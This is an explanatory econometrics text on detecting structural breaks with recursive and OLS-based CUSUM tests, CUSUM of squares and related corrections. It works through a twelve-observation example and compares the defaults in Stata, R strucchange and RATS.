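# Detecting structural breaks with CUSUM tests and choosing the data for a forecasting model

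## The forecasting problem and what counts as a structural break

In econometrics, a structural break is a lasting change in a regression's coefficients or error variance. Breaks matter for forecasting because a model estimated on past data uses the past relationship to predict the future. If that relationship has changed, the forecasts can miss in the same direction period after period, and adding more data from before the change will not fix this. CUSUM (cumulative sum) tests are among the oldest tools for checking whether a relationship has held. They add up a regression's residuals over time and signal instability when the running total strays too far from zero.

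### A forecasting regression and its errors

The simplest forecasting regression has one predictor:

yₜ₊₁ = α + βxₜ + eₜ₊₁

Here y is the series to forecast, x is a variable the forecaster already knows at time t, α is the intercept, β is the slope, and e is the error, the part of y that x does not explain. For US output growth, x might be the term spread, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. Ordinary least squares (OLS) estimates the unknown α and β by minimizing the sum of squared residuals, where a residual is the gap between an observation and its fitted value. The forecaster then puts the latest x into the estimated equation to get the forecast.

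Without x, only α remains. OLS sets α to the average of the observations, so the forecast is the past mean. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, uses the mean of the previous twenty years as the benchmark for predicting the US equity premium, the extra return that shares earn over safe assets.

Those twenty years are an estimation window, the past observations on which the forecaster estimates the model. A window can cover the whole history and grow with each new observation, or it can roll forward at a fixed length, dropping the oldest observation as each new one arrives. A forecaster who suspects a break can also start the window after it, but the estimates are then noisier because they use fewer observations.

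Researchers usually judge forecasts by the mean squared forecast error (MSFE), the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes. To avoid waiting years for new outcomes, they usually estimate the model on the first part of the sample, forecast the next observation, record the error, add that observation to the estimation data and repeat. *Nonstationarity II*, a chapter of an online econometrics textbook, gives an example with 40 quarterly forecasts of US GDP growth from 2003 to 2012. The forecast errors had a standard deviation of 2.67 percentage points, while the regression's residuals on data through 2002 had a standard error of 2.39. Forecast errors are normally somewhat larger than residuals even without a break, because OLS chooses the coefficients that best fit the estimation data.

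Twelve invented numbers make the forecaster's difficulty concrete:

2, 4, 3, 3, 2, 4, 3, 3, 5, 7, 6, 6

The first eight observations average 3 and the last four average 6. The break date, meaning the last observation before the change, is 8, and the break fraction, that date as a share of the sample, is 8/12, or two thirds. The mean of all twelve is 4, so a forecaster who uses the full window predicts 4 for the thirteenth value, although each of the last four was higher. If the next four outcomes are again 5, 7, 6 and 6, the forecast of 4 has an MSFE of 4.5, while a forecast of 6, the mean of the last four observations, has an MSFE of 0.5.

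### Kinds of change

A regression with a single break at date T₁ has coefficients α₁ and β₁ up to T₁, and α₂ and β₂ afterwards. In a partial break, only some of the coefficients change.

An intercept break shifts the level of the series, as in the worked series. A standard real example is the annual flow of the Nile, which dropped in 1898. *Empirical Fluctuation Processes*, a help page for the R package strucchange, links the drop to the first Aswan dam. A slope break changes how strongly y responds to x. The relationship between the term spread and later US GDP growth appears to have changed this way around the end of 1980, but the textbook's test covers the intercept and slopes together, so it cannot show whether the slopes alone changed.

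In an error-variance break, the typical size of the errors changes, while the coefficients can stay the same. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, a set of lecture slides, estimates that the error variance of a US GDP growth regression fell from 14.8 before 1983 to 4.9 after, as part of the decline in volatility that economists call the Great Moderation. Such a break need not change the forecast itself, but it makes the intervals around the forecast inaccurate. A forecaster in 1995 who pooled all the data since 1960 would have drawn intervals that were too wide.

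Change can also be abrupt or gradual. Road casualties among British drivers shifted when Britain made seat belts compulsory in 1983. According to work that Rossi cites, the long-run trend of inflation has moved over the years with no single date of change. Both kinds of change count as structural breaks if they last.

A regime shift is a move of the process into a different state, which may later reverse or recur. It is a structural break only if it lasts. Recessions are temporary, so they are regime shifts but not structural breaks. Rossi describes a forecaster who always predicts a country's average growth. The forecast is too high in every recession and too low in every expansion, but over a long sample the errors can cancel, making the forecast look unbiased. Discarding old data would be a poor response because those data include earlier recessions. At the end of a sample, however, a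 forecaster often cannot tell whether the latest change is temporary or lasting. In the worked series, for example, the last four values don't rule out a return to 3.

Whether there is a break also depends on which regression the forecaster uses. Dufour (1982), in *Recursive Stability Analysis of Linear Regression Relationships*, points out that a changing coefficient can always be attributed to a variable missing from the model. If the Nile regression includes an indicator that equals 1 once the dam affects the flow, constant coefficients may fit the whole century. This helps explain the past but is much less useful for forecasting, because the forecaster would have needed to know in advance about the dam, or about whatever causes the next break.

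### What a test can and cannot establish

Researchers test for breaks by looking for evidence against a null hypothesis, which here is that the coefficients were the same throughout the sample. In some tests, the null also includes a constant error variance. The researcher computes a statistic that tends to be large when the null is false, and rejects the null if the statistic exceeds a critical value, a threshold it would rarely cross if the null were true.

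The size of such a test is the chance that it rejects when there is no break, and researchers usually choose the critical value to make this 5 percent. Its power is the chance that it rejects when there is a break, which depends on how large the break is, when it occurred and how noisy the data are.

Hansen (1992) measured the size and power of a stability test for a regression of annual US output growth on the previous year's growth, with data from 1889 to 1987. Separate estimates gave a coefficient of −0.12 up to 1929, 0.60 from 1930 to 1947 and 0.05 afterwards. Although these estimates differ widely, the test, a relative of the CUSUM tests, did not reject a constant coefficient at the 10 percent level. Its statistic was 0.19, and the critical value was 0.353. In 2,000 artificial samples generated with constant coefficients, the test rejected 11 percent of the time, close to its nominal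 size of 10 percent. In artificial data where the coefficient did vary, it rejected only 30 percent of the time, so it missed the change in about seven samples out of ten.

Failing to find a break therefore does not establish that the relationship is stable. The test may have had too little power to detect a break, and the statistic alone does not distinguish this from stability. A rejection is evidence against stability, provided the test has the correct size.

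### The trouble with an unknown date

In 1960 the economist Gregory Chow proposed what became the standard test for a break at a known date. The researcher splits the sample at that date, fits the regression to each part, and asks whether the two fits together leave much smaller squared residuals than one regression on everything. With k coefficients and n observations, the statistic is

F = [(SSE − SSE₁ − SSE₂) / k] ÷ [(SSE₁ + SSE₂) / (n − 2k)]

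where SSE is the sum of squared residuals from the full sample, and SSE₁ and SSE₂ are the sums from the two parts. This form assumes the same error variance before and after. In the worked series, SSE around the overall mean of 4 is 30. Splitting after the eighth observation leaves 4 in the first part and 2 in the second, so F = 24 ÷ 0.6 = 40, against a 5 percent critical value of 4.96. A forecaster who wrongly placed the change after the fourth observation would get F = 2.5 and keep the null.

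The Chow test requires a known break date, which the forecaster usually doesn't have. Splitting the sample at the midpoint is arbitrary and can miss a break elsewhere. If the researcher instead plots the data and tests where the plot jumps, the ordinary critical value no longer applies, because the date was chosen for looking like a break. Choosing a date from historical events can hide the same problem. Hansen gives the example of the 1974 oil shock. Economists "know" that it marks a slowdown in output because they saw output slow down afterwards, so a Chow test at 1974 is not an independent check.

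The remaining option is to compute the statistic at every possible date and keep the largest, as Richard Quandt suggested, also in 1960. Each extra date is another chance for random noise to produce a large value. For one coefficient in a long sample, the ordinary 5 percent critical value is 3.84. A researcher who searches the middle 70 percent of the dates and compares the largest statistic with 3.84 will reject a stable relationship roughly 40 percent of the time. Keeping the false rejection rate at 5 percent requires a critical value of 8.68. The standard theory fails here because under the null hypothesis there is no break, and so no break date to estimate.

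Quandt's idea saw little use before about 1990 because statisticians had not yet worked out the right critical values. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, lists tests for a break of unknown timing among three major innovations of the preceding fifteen years. The best known is the sup-Wald test, which compares the coefficients before and after each candidate date and keeps the largest statistic. The term-spread evidence comes from a test of the same family, whose largest F statistic, 6.65, falls at the fourth quarter of 1980. This exceeds the 5 percent critical value of 4.71 that applies when the break date is found by searching. The ordinary critical value for three coefficients would be about 2.60.

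Even the corrected critical values are approximations that assume a long sample. In Hansen's 2012 lecture, a sup-Wald test on a GDP growth regression with seven coefficients, using quarterly data from 1960 to 2011, gives a statistic of 27 and a p-value of 0.008. The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least that large if there were no break. Hansen then ran a bootstrap, which simulates many data sets without a break and recomputes the statistic on each. The p-value rose to 0.106, so the apparent break in the coefficients was no longer significant. *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (2025) recommends always taking critical values from the bootstrap, even where tables exist.

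### Two tests with one name

Brown, Durbin and Evans (1975) developed a way to test for instability without choosing a break date or searching for one. It uses recursive residuals, which are the standardized errors from forecasting each observation with a regression fitted only on earlier observations. Dufour describes this as simulating the model's use as a forecasting instrument, which explains much of its appeal to forecasters. While the relationship holds, the errors scatter around zero and their running sum has no systematic drift. After a break, the errors tend to fall on one side of zero, so the sum drifts. Brown, Durbin and Evans emphasized graphs and wanted significance tests to serve as "yardsticks for the interpretation of data" more than as automatic verdicts.

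Researchers used this recursive CUSUM test widely in the late 1970s and early 1980s, until theoretical work showed that it detects little besides shifts in the intercept. Ploberger and Krämer (1992), in *The CUSUM Test with OLS Residuals*, then built a second version from the ordinary residuals of a single regression on the whole sample. They found that neither this version nor the 1975 test was uniformly more powerful.

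Both versions are called the "CUSUM test", and software packages differ in which one they run. Stata's *estat sbcusum* and the R package strucchange use recursive residuals unless the user asks for OLS ones. In Python, statsmodels' *breaks_cusumolsresid* uses OLS residuals, while MATLAB's *cusumtest* uses recursive residuals or their squares. The squared version is a third test, the CUSUM of squares, which also dates from 1975 and mainly detects changes in the error variance. *Backward CUSUM for Testing and Monitoring Structural Change* (2020) makes the case for a newer variant, the backward CUSUM, which accumulates recursive residuals from the end of the sample.

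The type of CUSUM test matters because the critical values differ. In Stata's output, the 5 percent critical value is 0.948 for the recursive CUSUM test and 1.358 for the OLS-CUSUM test, so a statistic of 1.1 is enough to reject stability under the first test but not the second.

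## Computing the two CUSUM tests

The two CUSUM tests use different residuals, so their running totals need different boundaries. Below, n is the number of observations and k is the number of estimated coefficients. The example series has n = 12, and its model contains only a mean, so k = 1.

### Recursive residuals

The recursive residual for observation t is the outcome yₜ minus its forecast from the regression fitted to the t − 1 earlier observations.

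These raw errors are not comparable across dates, because early forecasts rest on less data. When the model is just a mean, the error for observation t combines the noise in yₜ, which has variance σ², with the error in the estimated mean, which has variance σ²/(t − 1). The total is σ²(1 + 1/(t − 1)). That is 2σ² at the second observation and 1.09σ² at the twelfth. Dividing each error by the square root of the bracket gives all the residuals the same variance, σ²:

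wₜ = (yₜ − ȳₜ₋₁) / √(1 + 1/(t − 1))

where ȳₜ₋₁ is the mean of the first t − 1 observations. With predictors in the regression, the formula becomes

wₜ = (yₜ − xₜ′bₜ₋₁) / √(1 + xₜ′(Xₜ₋₁′Xₜ₋₁)⁻¹xₜ)

Here xₜ is the list of predictor values at date t (with a 1 for the intercept), bₜ₋₁ is the list of coefficients estimated on the earlier observations, and Xₜ₋₁ is the table of earlier predictor values. The second term under the root is large when xₜ is far from the earlier data, because such a forecast depends heavily on the estimated slope. The first k observations have no recursive residual because estimating k coefficients takes at least k observations, so there are n − k residuals.

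The recursive residuals are also uncorrelated with each other, even though neighbouring forecasts use almost the same data. In the mean-only model, the forecast for date t is ȳₜ₋₁. For any earlier date s, this mean includes yₛ, so its covariance with yₛ is σ²/(t − 1). Its covariance with the earlier mean ȳₛ₋₁ is also σ²/(t − 1). The earlier forecast error is yₛ − ȳₛ₋₁, so the two covariances cancel and the later forecast is uncorrelated with that error. Dufour notes that the result holds for the classical regression model in general: if the coefficients are stable, the recursive residuals have mean zero, equal variances and no correlation.

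OLS residuals do not have this property. In *Backward CUSUM for Testing and Monitoring Structural Change*, Otto and Breitung point out that OLS residuals are slightly autocorrelated in any finite sample, and that a break changes all of them, including those from before it. In the worked series, the first eight OLS residuals average −1, although there was no break in that period, because the later values pulled the full-sample mean up to 4. The recursive residuals up to observation 8 are the same as they would have been without a break.

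### The recursive CUSUM test

The test statistic starts from the scaled running sum

W(r) = (w₍ₖ₊₁₎ + … + wₜ) / (σ̂√(n − k)), with r = (t − k)/(n − k)

where σ̂ is an estimate of the residuals' standard deviation and r is the share of the residuals that the sum has used so far, running from 0 to 1.

If there is no break, the sum of m uncorrelated residuals has variance mσ². Dividing the sum by σ√(n − k) gives W(r), which has variance m/(n − k) = r, the share of the sample used so far. The path of W(r) starts at 0 and moves in uncorrelated steps. As n grows, the steps become smaller and more numerous, and the path comes to resemble Brownian motion, the continuous random path with these properties. By the central limit theorem, this holds in long samples even when the errors are not normal. A break adds a drift to the path.

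The boundaries around zero must be set so that a stable path has only a 5 percent probability of ever crossing them. At any single date, a stable path lies within ±1.96√r about 95 percent of the time. But the forecaster checks every date, so a stable path would leave that band at some point much more than 5 percent of the time. The same problem arises when searching for a break date with Chow tests.

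Brown, Durbin and Evans used a pair of straight lines, ±λ(1 + 2r). The lines start at ±λ and widen to ±3λ at the end of the sample. A boundary proportional to √r would follow the spread of the path more closely, but the straight lines have a crossing probability that one can write down. As the 2002 paper on strucchange explains the choice, 1 + 2r is the line that touches a curve proportional to √r at the middle of the sample, r = 0.5. The value of λ for a test of size α solves, to a close approximation,

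Q(3λ) + exp(−4λ²)(1 − Q(λ)) = α/2

where Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. (The Stata manual prints Φ in place of Q. The equation has a solution only if Φ there means the upper tail, and not the cumulative probability it usually stands for.) At α = 0.05 the solution is λ = 0.948. The values for the 10 and 1 percent levels are 0.850 and 1.143. Otto and Breitung checked these numbers by simulating 100,000 Brownian paths, each on a grid of 50,000 points, and got 0.947 at the 5 percent level.

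Software usually reports the largest value of |W(r)|/(1 + 2r) over all dates. This value exceeds 0.948 exactly when the plotted path crosses the lines.

For the worked series, the calculation goes like this:

| t | yₜ | Mean of earlier values | Forecast error | wₜ | Running sum | Ratio to 1 + 2r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.41 | 0.19 |
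| 4 | 3 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.41 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 2 | 3.00 | −1.00 | −0.89 | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.80 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.62 | 0.15 |
| 7 | 3 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.62 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 3 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.62 | 0.13 |
| 9 | 5 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.89 | 3.50 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 7 | 3.22 | 3.78 | 3.58 | 7.08 | 0.49 |
| 11 | 6 | 3.60 | 2.40 | 2.29 | 9.37 | 0.61 |
| 12 | 6 | 3.82 | 2.18 | 2.09 | 11.46 | 0.70 |

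The squared recursive residuals sum to 30. The squared OLS residuals always have the same sum, so either set gives σ̂ = √(30/11) = 1.651. The scaling factor is 1.651 × √11 = 5.477. At the last observation, the path is 11.46/5.477 = 2.09 and the boundary function is 1 + 2 = 3, so the ratio is 0.70. No earlier date gives a larger ratio. Since 0.70 is below 0.948, the test does not reject stability. The p-value is about 0.25.

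As theory predicts, the path stays near zero until observation 8, and every residual after that is positive. But only four residuals follow the break, and the later ones are smaller than the full shift of 3 because the forecast, which is the mean of the earlier values, rises from 3.00 to 3.82.

This calculation estimated σ from the squared recursive residuals without subtracting their average, as many programs do. If the relationship is stable, the expected average is zero and the choice makes little difference. After a break, the residuals can drift away from zero, and leaving the average in counts that drift as noise, which raises the estimate of σ and lowers the statistic. In the worked series, the recursive residuals average 1.04. Subtracting this average reduces the estimated variance from 2.73 to 1.64 and raises the statistic from 0.70 to 0.90, which is above the 10 percent critical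 value of 0.850 but below the 5 percent value of 0.948. *A modification of the cusum test* (Alt and Krämer, 1986) reports simulations in which an alternative estimate of the variance improves the test's power.

### The OLS-CUSUM test

The second test needs only one regression, on the whole sample. Its statistic is the largest absolute value of

W⁰(r) = (û₁ + … + ûₜ) / (σ̂√n), with r = t/n

where ûₜ is the OLS residual, σ̂² is the sum of squared residuals divided by n − k, and n appears under the root because every observation now has a residual.

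If the regression has an intercept, these residuals sum to zero over the full sample. OLS chooses the intercept that minimizes the sum of squared residuals. If the residuals had a positive sum, raising the intercept slightly would reduce the sum of squares, and if they had a negative sum, lowering it would. The path of W⁰ therefore starts at 0 and returns to 0 at the last observation, whatever happens in between. Without an intercept, the residuals need not sum to zero. El-Shagi and Giesen (2010), in *Testing for Structural Breaks at Unknown Time*, warn that CUSUM-type tests give biased results in a model without a constant.

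Under stability, such a path converges to a Brownian bridge, which is Brownian motion fixed at zero at both ends. In the mean-only model, the path ends at zero because the sample mean is subtracted from every observation. This lowers the running total after t observations by t times the mean, which is a share t/n of the final total. The limit is therefore W(r) − rW(1), where W is standard Brownian motion and r is the fraction of the sample observed so far. Its variance is r(1 − r), which is largest at mid-sample and zero at the ends.

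The usual boundaries here are two horizontal lines at ±c, where c solves

2[exp(−2c²) − exp(−8c²) + exp(−18c²) − …] = α

Only the first term of the series matters at ordinary significance levels. Setting 2exp(−2c²) = 0.05 gives the 5 percent critical value, c = √(ln(40)/2) = 1.358. The 10 percent value is 1.224 and the 1 percent value is 1.628.

On the worked series, subtract the mean of 4 from each observation to get the residuals

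−2, 0, −1, −1, −2, 0, −1, −1, 1, 3, 2, 2

and add them up in order:

−2, −2, −3, −4, −6, −6, −7, −8, −7, −4, −2, 0

The largest total in absolute value is 8, after observation 8. The squared residuals sum to 30, so σ̂ is again 1.651, and the statistic is 8/(1.651 × √12) = 8/5.72 = 1.40. This exceeds 1.358, so the test rejects stability at the 5 percent level, with a p-value of 0.04.

The running total has a simple meaning in this model. After t observations it equals

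[t(n − t)/n] × (mean of the first t observations − mean of the rest)

At t = 8 that is (8 × 4/12) × (3 − 6) = −8. The OLS-CUSUM test therefore compares the average before each date with the average after it, and gives the most weight to dates near the middle, where both averages use many observations. The recursive test compares each observation only with earlier ones.

One test rejects and the other does not, on the same twelve observations. Ploberger and Krämer derived the limiting distribution of the OLS version so that researchers could use it with a table of critical values, like the recursive version. But both sets of critical values are for infinitely long samples, so they are rough for twelve observations. A continuous path can cross a boundary at any moment, but this one can cross at only twelve points, which tends to make the true false-rejection rate lower than 5 percent. The estimate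 of σ is also uncertain because it has only eleven degrees of freedom, and the normal approximation is less reliable in such a small sample. The statistic of 1.40 is too close to the critical value of 1.358 to treat the p-value of 0.04 as exact.

### Reading the plots

Most researchers plot the path with its boundaries, because its shape is more informative than the statistic. The direction of the path matters more than its height at any one date, which only reflects what has accumulated so far. A run of residuals with the same sign moves the path steadily up or down, and a change of direction marks a change in the relationship.

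In the recursive test, a path that stays near zero and then drifts in one direction suggests a break near where the drift begins. If the path crosses the boundary, it does so later, sometimes much later, so the crossing date is not an estimate of the break date. In the worked series, the drift begins at observation 9 and the path never reaches the boundary.

With one break in the mean, the OLS path instead runs roughly straight to a peak or trough at the break and then straight back to zero. In the worked series, it falls by 1 per observation on average until observation 8 and rises by 2 per observation afterwards, because the two means, 3 and 6, are 1 below and 2 above the full-sample mean of 4. The path always ends at zero because the OLS residuals sum to zero, so its return is not a sign that the relationship has recovered, although the plot can give that impression.

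The Stata manual gives an example in which the two plots agree. The data are the quarterly growth rate of US wholesale prices from 1960 to 1990 (123 observations), regressed on a constant only. The recursive statistic is 1.903 and the OLS statistic is 1.985, and both exceed their 1 percent critical values. The recursive path leaves its 99 percent band near the middle of the sample. Inflation in the 1970s was well above its earlier level, so a constant mean does not fit the whole period.

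With more than one break, the OLS path can have more than one turning point. The 2002 strucchange paper includes a regression of monthly US consumer spending on personal income for 1970 to 1989. The OLS path peaks twice, matching bumps in the ratio of spending to income around 1974 and 1982, though with a lag of a few observations. The statistic is 2.76 and the p-value is about 0.0000005. That p-value is less trustworthy than it looks, because the paper's conditions for the tests exclude trending data, and both income and spending trend strongly upwards over those twenty years. In the current manual for the package, *Testing, Monitoring, and Dating Structural Changes*, Zeileis, Leisch and colleagues (2026) instead regress monthly changes in spending on monthly changes in income and on the previous month's gap between spending and its usual relation to income.

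### Curved boundaries

The straight lines fit the spread of the paths poorly near the ends of the sample. This is easiest to see for the OLS-CUSUM test. A Brownian bridge has standard deviation √(r(1 − r)), which is 0.5 at mid-sample and 0.3 at r = 0.1 or r = 0.9. To cross the line, a path with a break at r = 0.9 must reach the same height as one with a break in the middle, although a stable path would hardly ever come near that height so late in the sample.

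*p values and alternative boundaries for CUSUM tests* (Zeileis, 2000) proposed boundaries proportional to the standard deviation of the limiting path. These are λ√r for the recursive test and λ√(r(1 − r)) for the OLS test, with new values of λ because the crossing probabilities change. The paper was published as *Alternative boundaries for CUSUM tests* (Zeileis, 2004). The new boundaries help the OLS test find early and late breaks, but the recursive test remains weak at finding them.

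The curved boundary makes little difference to the worked series, whose CUSUM peaks at r = 2/3, where the boundary is still 94 percent as high as at mid-sample. In simulations of short samples, with 100 observations, El-Shagi and Giesen found that tests with curved boundaries rejected a stable relationship less often than the nominal rate, and they used corrected critical values to reduce the problem.

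### The CUSUM of squares

A change in the error variance need not push the running sum of residuals in either direction, since the errors still average zero. To detect one, Brown, Durbin and Evans added up the squared recursive residuals and expressed the total as a share of the final total:

Sₜ = (w²₍ₖ₊₁₎ + … + w²ₜ) / (w²₍ₖ₊₁₎ + … + w²ₙ)

Sₜ rises from 0 to 1. If the variance is constant, Sₜ should follow a straight line, reaching (t − k)/(n − k) at observation t. If the errors become smaller halfway through, Sₜ rises too fast at first and lies above the line. If they become larger, Sₜ rises too slowly at first and lies below it. The test statistic is the largest vertical gap between Sₜ and the line.

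With normal errors, a squared error has variance 2σ⁴, so the largest gap is multiplied by √(n/2) before it is compared with a critical value. In long samples, this statistic behaves like the maximum of a Brownian bridge, and its 5 percent critical value is 1.36, the same as for the OLS-CUSUM test. Nielsen and Sohkanen (2009), in *Asymptotic behaviour of the CUSUM of squares test*, simulated a million samples of 100 observations and found a true 5 percent value of about 1.27. With 1.36, the test rejected a constant variance 3.2 percent of the time instead of 5. They also proved that this long-sample behavior holds for autoregressions, which are regressions of a series on its own past values, when the data trend. A researcher can therefore run the test on levels of GDP without first removing the trend.

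In their application, they regressed log US GDP on its four previous quarterly values, a constant and a trend, with data from 1947 to 2006. They found evidence against a constant error variance, in line with the fall in volatility during the Great Moderation.

The factor of 2 comes from the normal distribution, so the test is unreliable when the errors have fatter tails. The right factor is K − 1, where K is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of the standardized errors. Kurtosis measures how fat a distribution's tails are and is 3 for the normal. For errors with a kurtosis of 6, the factor is 5, and a test that still uses 2 will reject a constant variance about 45 percent of the time in a long sample. Nielsen and Sohkanen correct this by estimating the factor from the fourth powers of the residuals.

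Researchers can also compute the CUSUM of squares from OLS residuals, as McCabe and Harrison (1980) did in *Testing the Constancy of Regression Relationships Over Time Using Least Squares Residuals*. In Nielsen and Sohkanen's simulations, the OLS and recursive versions had almost the same distribution, so the choice of residuals matters much less than it does for the ordinary CUSUM.

A large gap does not prove that the variance changed. In the worked series, the squared recursive residuals up to observation 8 add up to 4 out of 30, a share of 0.13, while the line is at 7/11, or 0.64. The gap of 0.50 gives a statistic of 1.23, not far below 1.36. Yet the variance is the same in both parts of the series, with the observations' average squared distance from their own mean equal to 0.5 before and after the break. The gap comes entirely from the shift in the mean, which produced large forecast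 errors. Estima's *CUSUMTESTS Procedure*, a help page for the econometrics program RATS, describes the CUSUM of squares as primarily a test of the residual variance, but a shift in the mean can also raise the statistic, as it does here.

According to *Money Demand, Own Interest Rates and Deregulation*, a 1987 discussion paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, the ordinary CUSUM responds to a disproportionate number of residuals with the same sign, while the CUSUM of squares responds more to haphazard changes in their size. In a RATS example with annual consumption and income data for 1950 to 1993, the ordinary CUSUM shows signs of a problem only near the end of the sample, but the CUSUM of squares clearly rejects stability. A forecaster who sees this pattern has reason to doubt at least the forecast intervals.

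### Autocorrelated errors

All the critical values so far assume that the regression errors are uncorrelated from one period to the next, which is often untrue of economic data. If output is above its usual level this quarter, it will probably be above it next quarter too, and a regression that leaves out this persistence will have runs of positive and negative residuals. These runs push the running sum away from zero for long stretches, which look like the drift that follows a break.

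The size of the problem follows from the variance of a sum. If errors are uncorrelated, the variance of their sum is n times the variance of one error. With correlation, the covariances between all pairs enter as well, and in a long sample the variance of the sum is about n times

ω² = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + γ₃ + …)

where γ₀ is the ordinary variance and γⱼ the covariance between errors j periods apart. This is the long-run variance. Suppose each error carries over half of the previous one, a first-order autocorrelation of 0.5. Then ω² is three times γ₀, and the CUSUM path swings √3, or 1.73, times as widely as its boundaries assume. The probability formulas above then give the false-rejection rate in a long sample. The OLS-CUSUM test, with its nominal size of 5 percent, rejects a perfectly stable relationship 57 percent of the time, and the recursive test 52 percent. With an autocorrelation of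 only 0.2, the rates are 17 and 16 percent.

#### Adding lags

The most direct remedy is to put the persistence into the regression. If the series has a constant mean μ and its deviations from the mean carry over at rate ρ, then

yₜ = (1 − ρ)μ + ρyₜ₋₁ + eₜ

and the errors e in this equation are uncorrelated. Including yₜ₋₁ as a predictor therefore removes the problem at its source. If one lag is not enough, the forecaster adds more.

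When a regression includes lagged values of y, its regressors contain past errors and are no longer fixed numbers, so the argument that the recursive residuals are uncorrelated holds only approximately. Dufour had suggested a modified CUSUM test for such regressions. Alt, Krämer and Ploberger (1988), in *Testing for Structural Change in Dynamic Models*, proved that both the modified test and the ordinary one keep their size asymptotically in such regressions, so the ordinary test is enough if the sample is long. Their result does not cover a regression with too few lags, whose errors remain autocorrelated.

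Caporale and Pittis (2004), in *Robustness of the CUSUM and CUSUM-of-Squares Tests to Serial Correlation*, found in simulations that the sizes of both tests were close to their nominal values when the regression included lags of both the dependent variable and the predictors. This remained true when the regression had more lags than it needed, which suggests that including one lag too many is safer than including one too few if the goal is to avoid false rejections.

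#### Correcting the variance

The alternative is to leave the regression alone and replace σ̂² in the statistic with an estimate of ω². The best-known estimator, due to Newey and West, adds up the estimated covariances with declining weights:

ω̂² = γ̂₀ + 2 Σ (1 − j/(m + 1)) γ̂ⱼ, for j = 1 to m

where the researcher chooses the number of lags m. Otto and Breitung show that, with this change, the recursive CUSUM has the same limiting distribution as before. They also describe a method of Robbins and colleagues, who first fit a time-series model to the residuals to remove the autocorrelation and then run the CUSUM on what is left.

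This approach is more natural for forecasts several periods ahead. A regression that predicts growth over the next four quarters has overlapping errors, because a surprise in one quarter affects four consecutive outcomes. The errors are therefore correlated at up to three lags even if the model is correct, and adding another lag of y to the predictors does not remove this correlation.

Otto and Breitung prefer to include enough lags in the regression rather than correct the test with an estimate of the long-run variance, because such estimates can distort the test's size in finite samples. The correction can also reduce power, since a break in the mean looks like autocorrelation in the residuals. In the worked series, a Newey–West estimate with one lag lowers the OLS-CUSUM statistic from 1.40 to 1.13, and the test no longer rejects.

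#### When neither remedy works

Both remedies assume that the correlation between observations dies out quickly as the gap between them grows. In series with long memory, such as some measures of financial volatility, it declines so slowly that the sum of the covariances in ω² is infinite. The running sum then grows faster than √n, so it still grows with the sample size after being scaled by √n and any finite variance estimate.

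Krämer and Sibbertsen (2002), in *Testing for Structural Changes in the Presence of Long Memory*, proved that with long-memory errors both CUSUM tests reject a stable relationship with a probability that approaches 1 as the sample grows. They also ran 1,000 simulations for each of several settings. With 200 observations and a memory parameter d of 0.2, where 0 means no long memory and stationary series stay below 0.5, the OLS-CUSUM test rejected about 50 percent of the time and the recursive test about 20 percent, at a nominal level of 5 percent. Distinguishing long memory from occasional breaks was an unsolved problem when they wrote. The distinction matters to a forecaster because old data remain informative under long memory but may mislead after a break.

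### Changing variance and fat tails

Like autocorrelation, a change in the error variance can cause false rejections. The ordinary CUSUM tests assume that this variance is constant, so they can reject when it changes even if the coefficients do not.

El-Shagi and Giesen simulated 100 observations in which the error variance jumped at mid-sample and the coefficients stayed constant. The OLS-CUSUM test rejected about three times as often as it should have, while the recursive test's rejection rate fell almost to zero. The cause is the single σ̂ that scales the whole path. When the variance rises, the pooled σ̂ is too large for the first half of the sample, so the path barely moves there and is then too far from the boundary to reach it in the noisy second half. When the variance falls, the path can cross the boundary early, and the recursive test often rejects even though the coefficients have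 not changed. US output growth fits this second case, because its error variance was larger before 1983.

Fat tails have a milder effect. With an error kurtosis of 10.9, the OLS-CUSUM test rejected 8.0 percent of the time and the recursive test 7.2 percent, at a nominal 5 percent level. With an extreme kurtosis of 735, the rates were 14.4 and 10.0 percent. Skewed errors made no additional difference. El-Shagi and Giesen used the curved boundaries throughout, so the exact rates may not carry over to the standard straight ones. The direction of the variance effects should carry over, because every version scales the path by one pooled σ̂.

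A forecaster who gets a rejection from the ordinary CUSUM test can plot the residuals, or the CUSUM of squares, to see whether the size of the residuals changed at about the same time. If it did, the rejection is weak evidence that the coefficients changed.

### What the software computes by default

Stata and strucchange both use recursive residuals by default. In Stata, *estat sbcusum* runs after *regress* on data declared as a time series. Its other defaults are a 95 percent band and the ordinary variance. The option *ols* switches to OLS residuals.

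In R, the strucchange function *efp* computes the CUSUM path and *sctest* runs the test. According to Zeileis and colleagues' manual for version 1.6-0, released in August 2026, the default is the ordinary variance. Setting *lrvar* to "Newey-West" or "Andrews" gives a long-run variance. Setting *dynamic* to TRUE adds a lagged observation to the regression. The boundaries are straight lines at the 5 percent level unless the user sets *alt.boundary* to TRUE.

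In RATS, the procedure *@CusumTests* takes a series of recursive residuals and draws both the ordinary CUSUM and the CUSUM of squares. Sample code from Estima, which publishes RATS, divides the running sum by the regression's standard error and draws the boundary lines at ±0.948√(n − k)(1 + 2r). This puts √(n − k) in the boundary instead of the path, which does not change the result.

None of these defaults protects against autocorrelation, so a forecaster who runs either CUSUM test with the default settings on a regression without lags gets the false-rejection rates reported on the previous pages.

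Programs also differ in how they estimate the variance, and in a short sample this can matter as much as the choice of test. All the figures below come from the worked series:

| Residuals | Variance estimate | Estimate | Statistic | 5% value | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive | Squares around zero, divided by 11 | 2.73 | 0.70 | 0.948 | 0.25 |
| Recursive | Squares around their average, divided by 11 | 1.64 | 0.90 | 0.948 | 0.07 |
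| OLS | Divided by 11 | 2.73 | 1.40 | 1.358 | 0.04 |
| OLS | Divided by 12 | 2.50 | 1.46 | 1.358 | 0.03 |
| OLS | Stata's printed formula | 2.33 | 1.51 | 1.358 | 0.02 |
| OLS | Newey–West, one lag | 4.18 | 1.13 | 1.358 | 0.16 |

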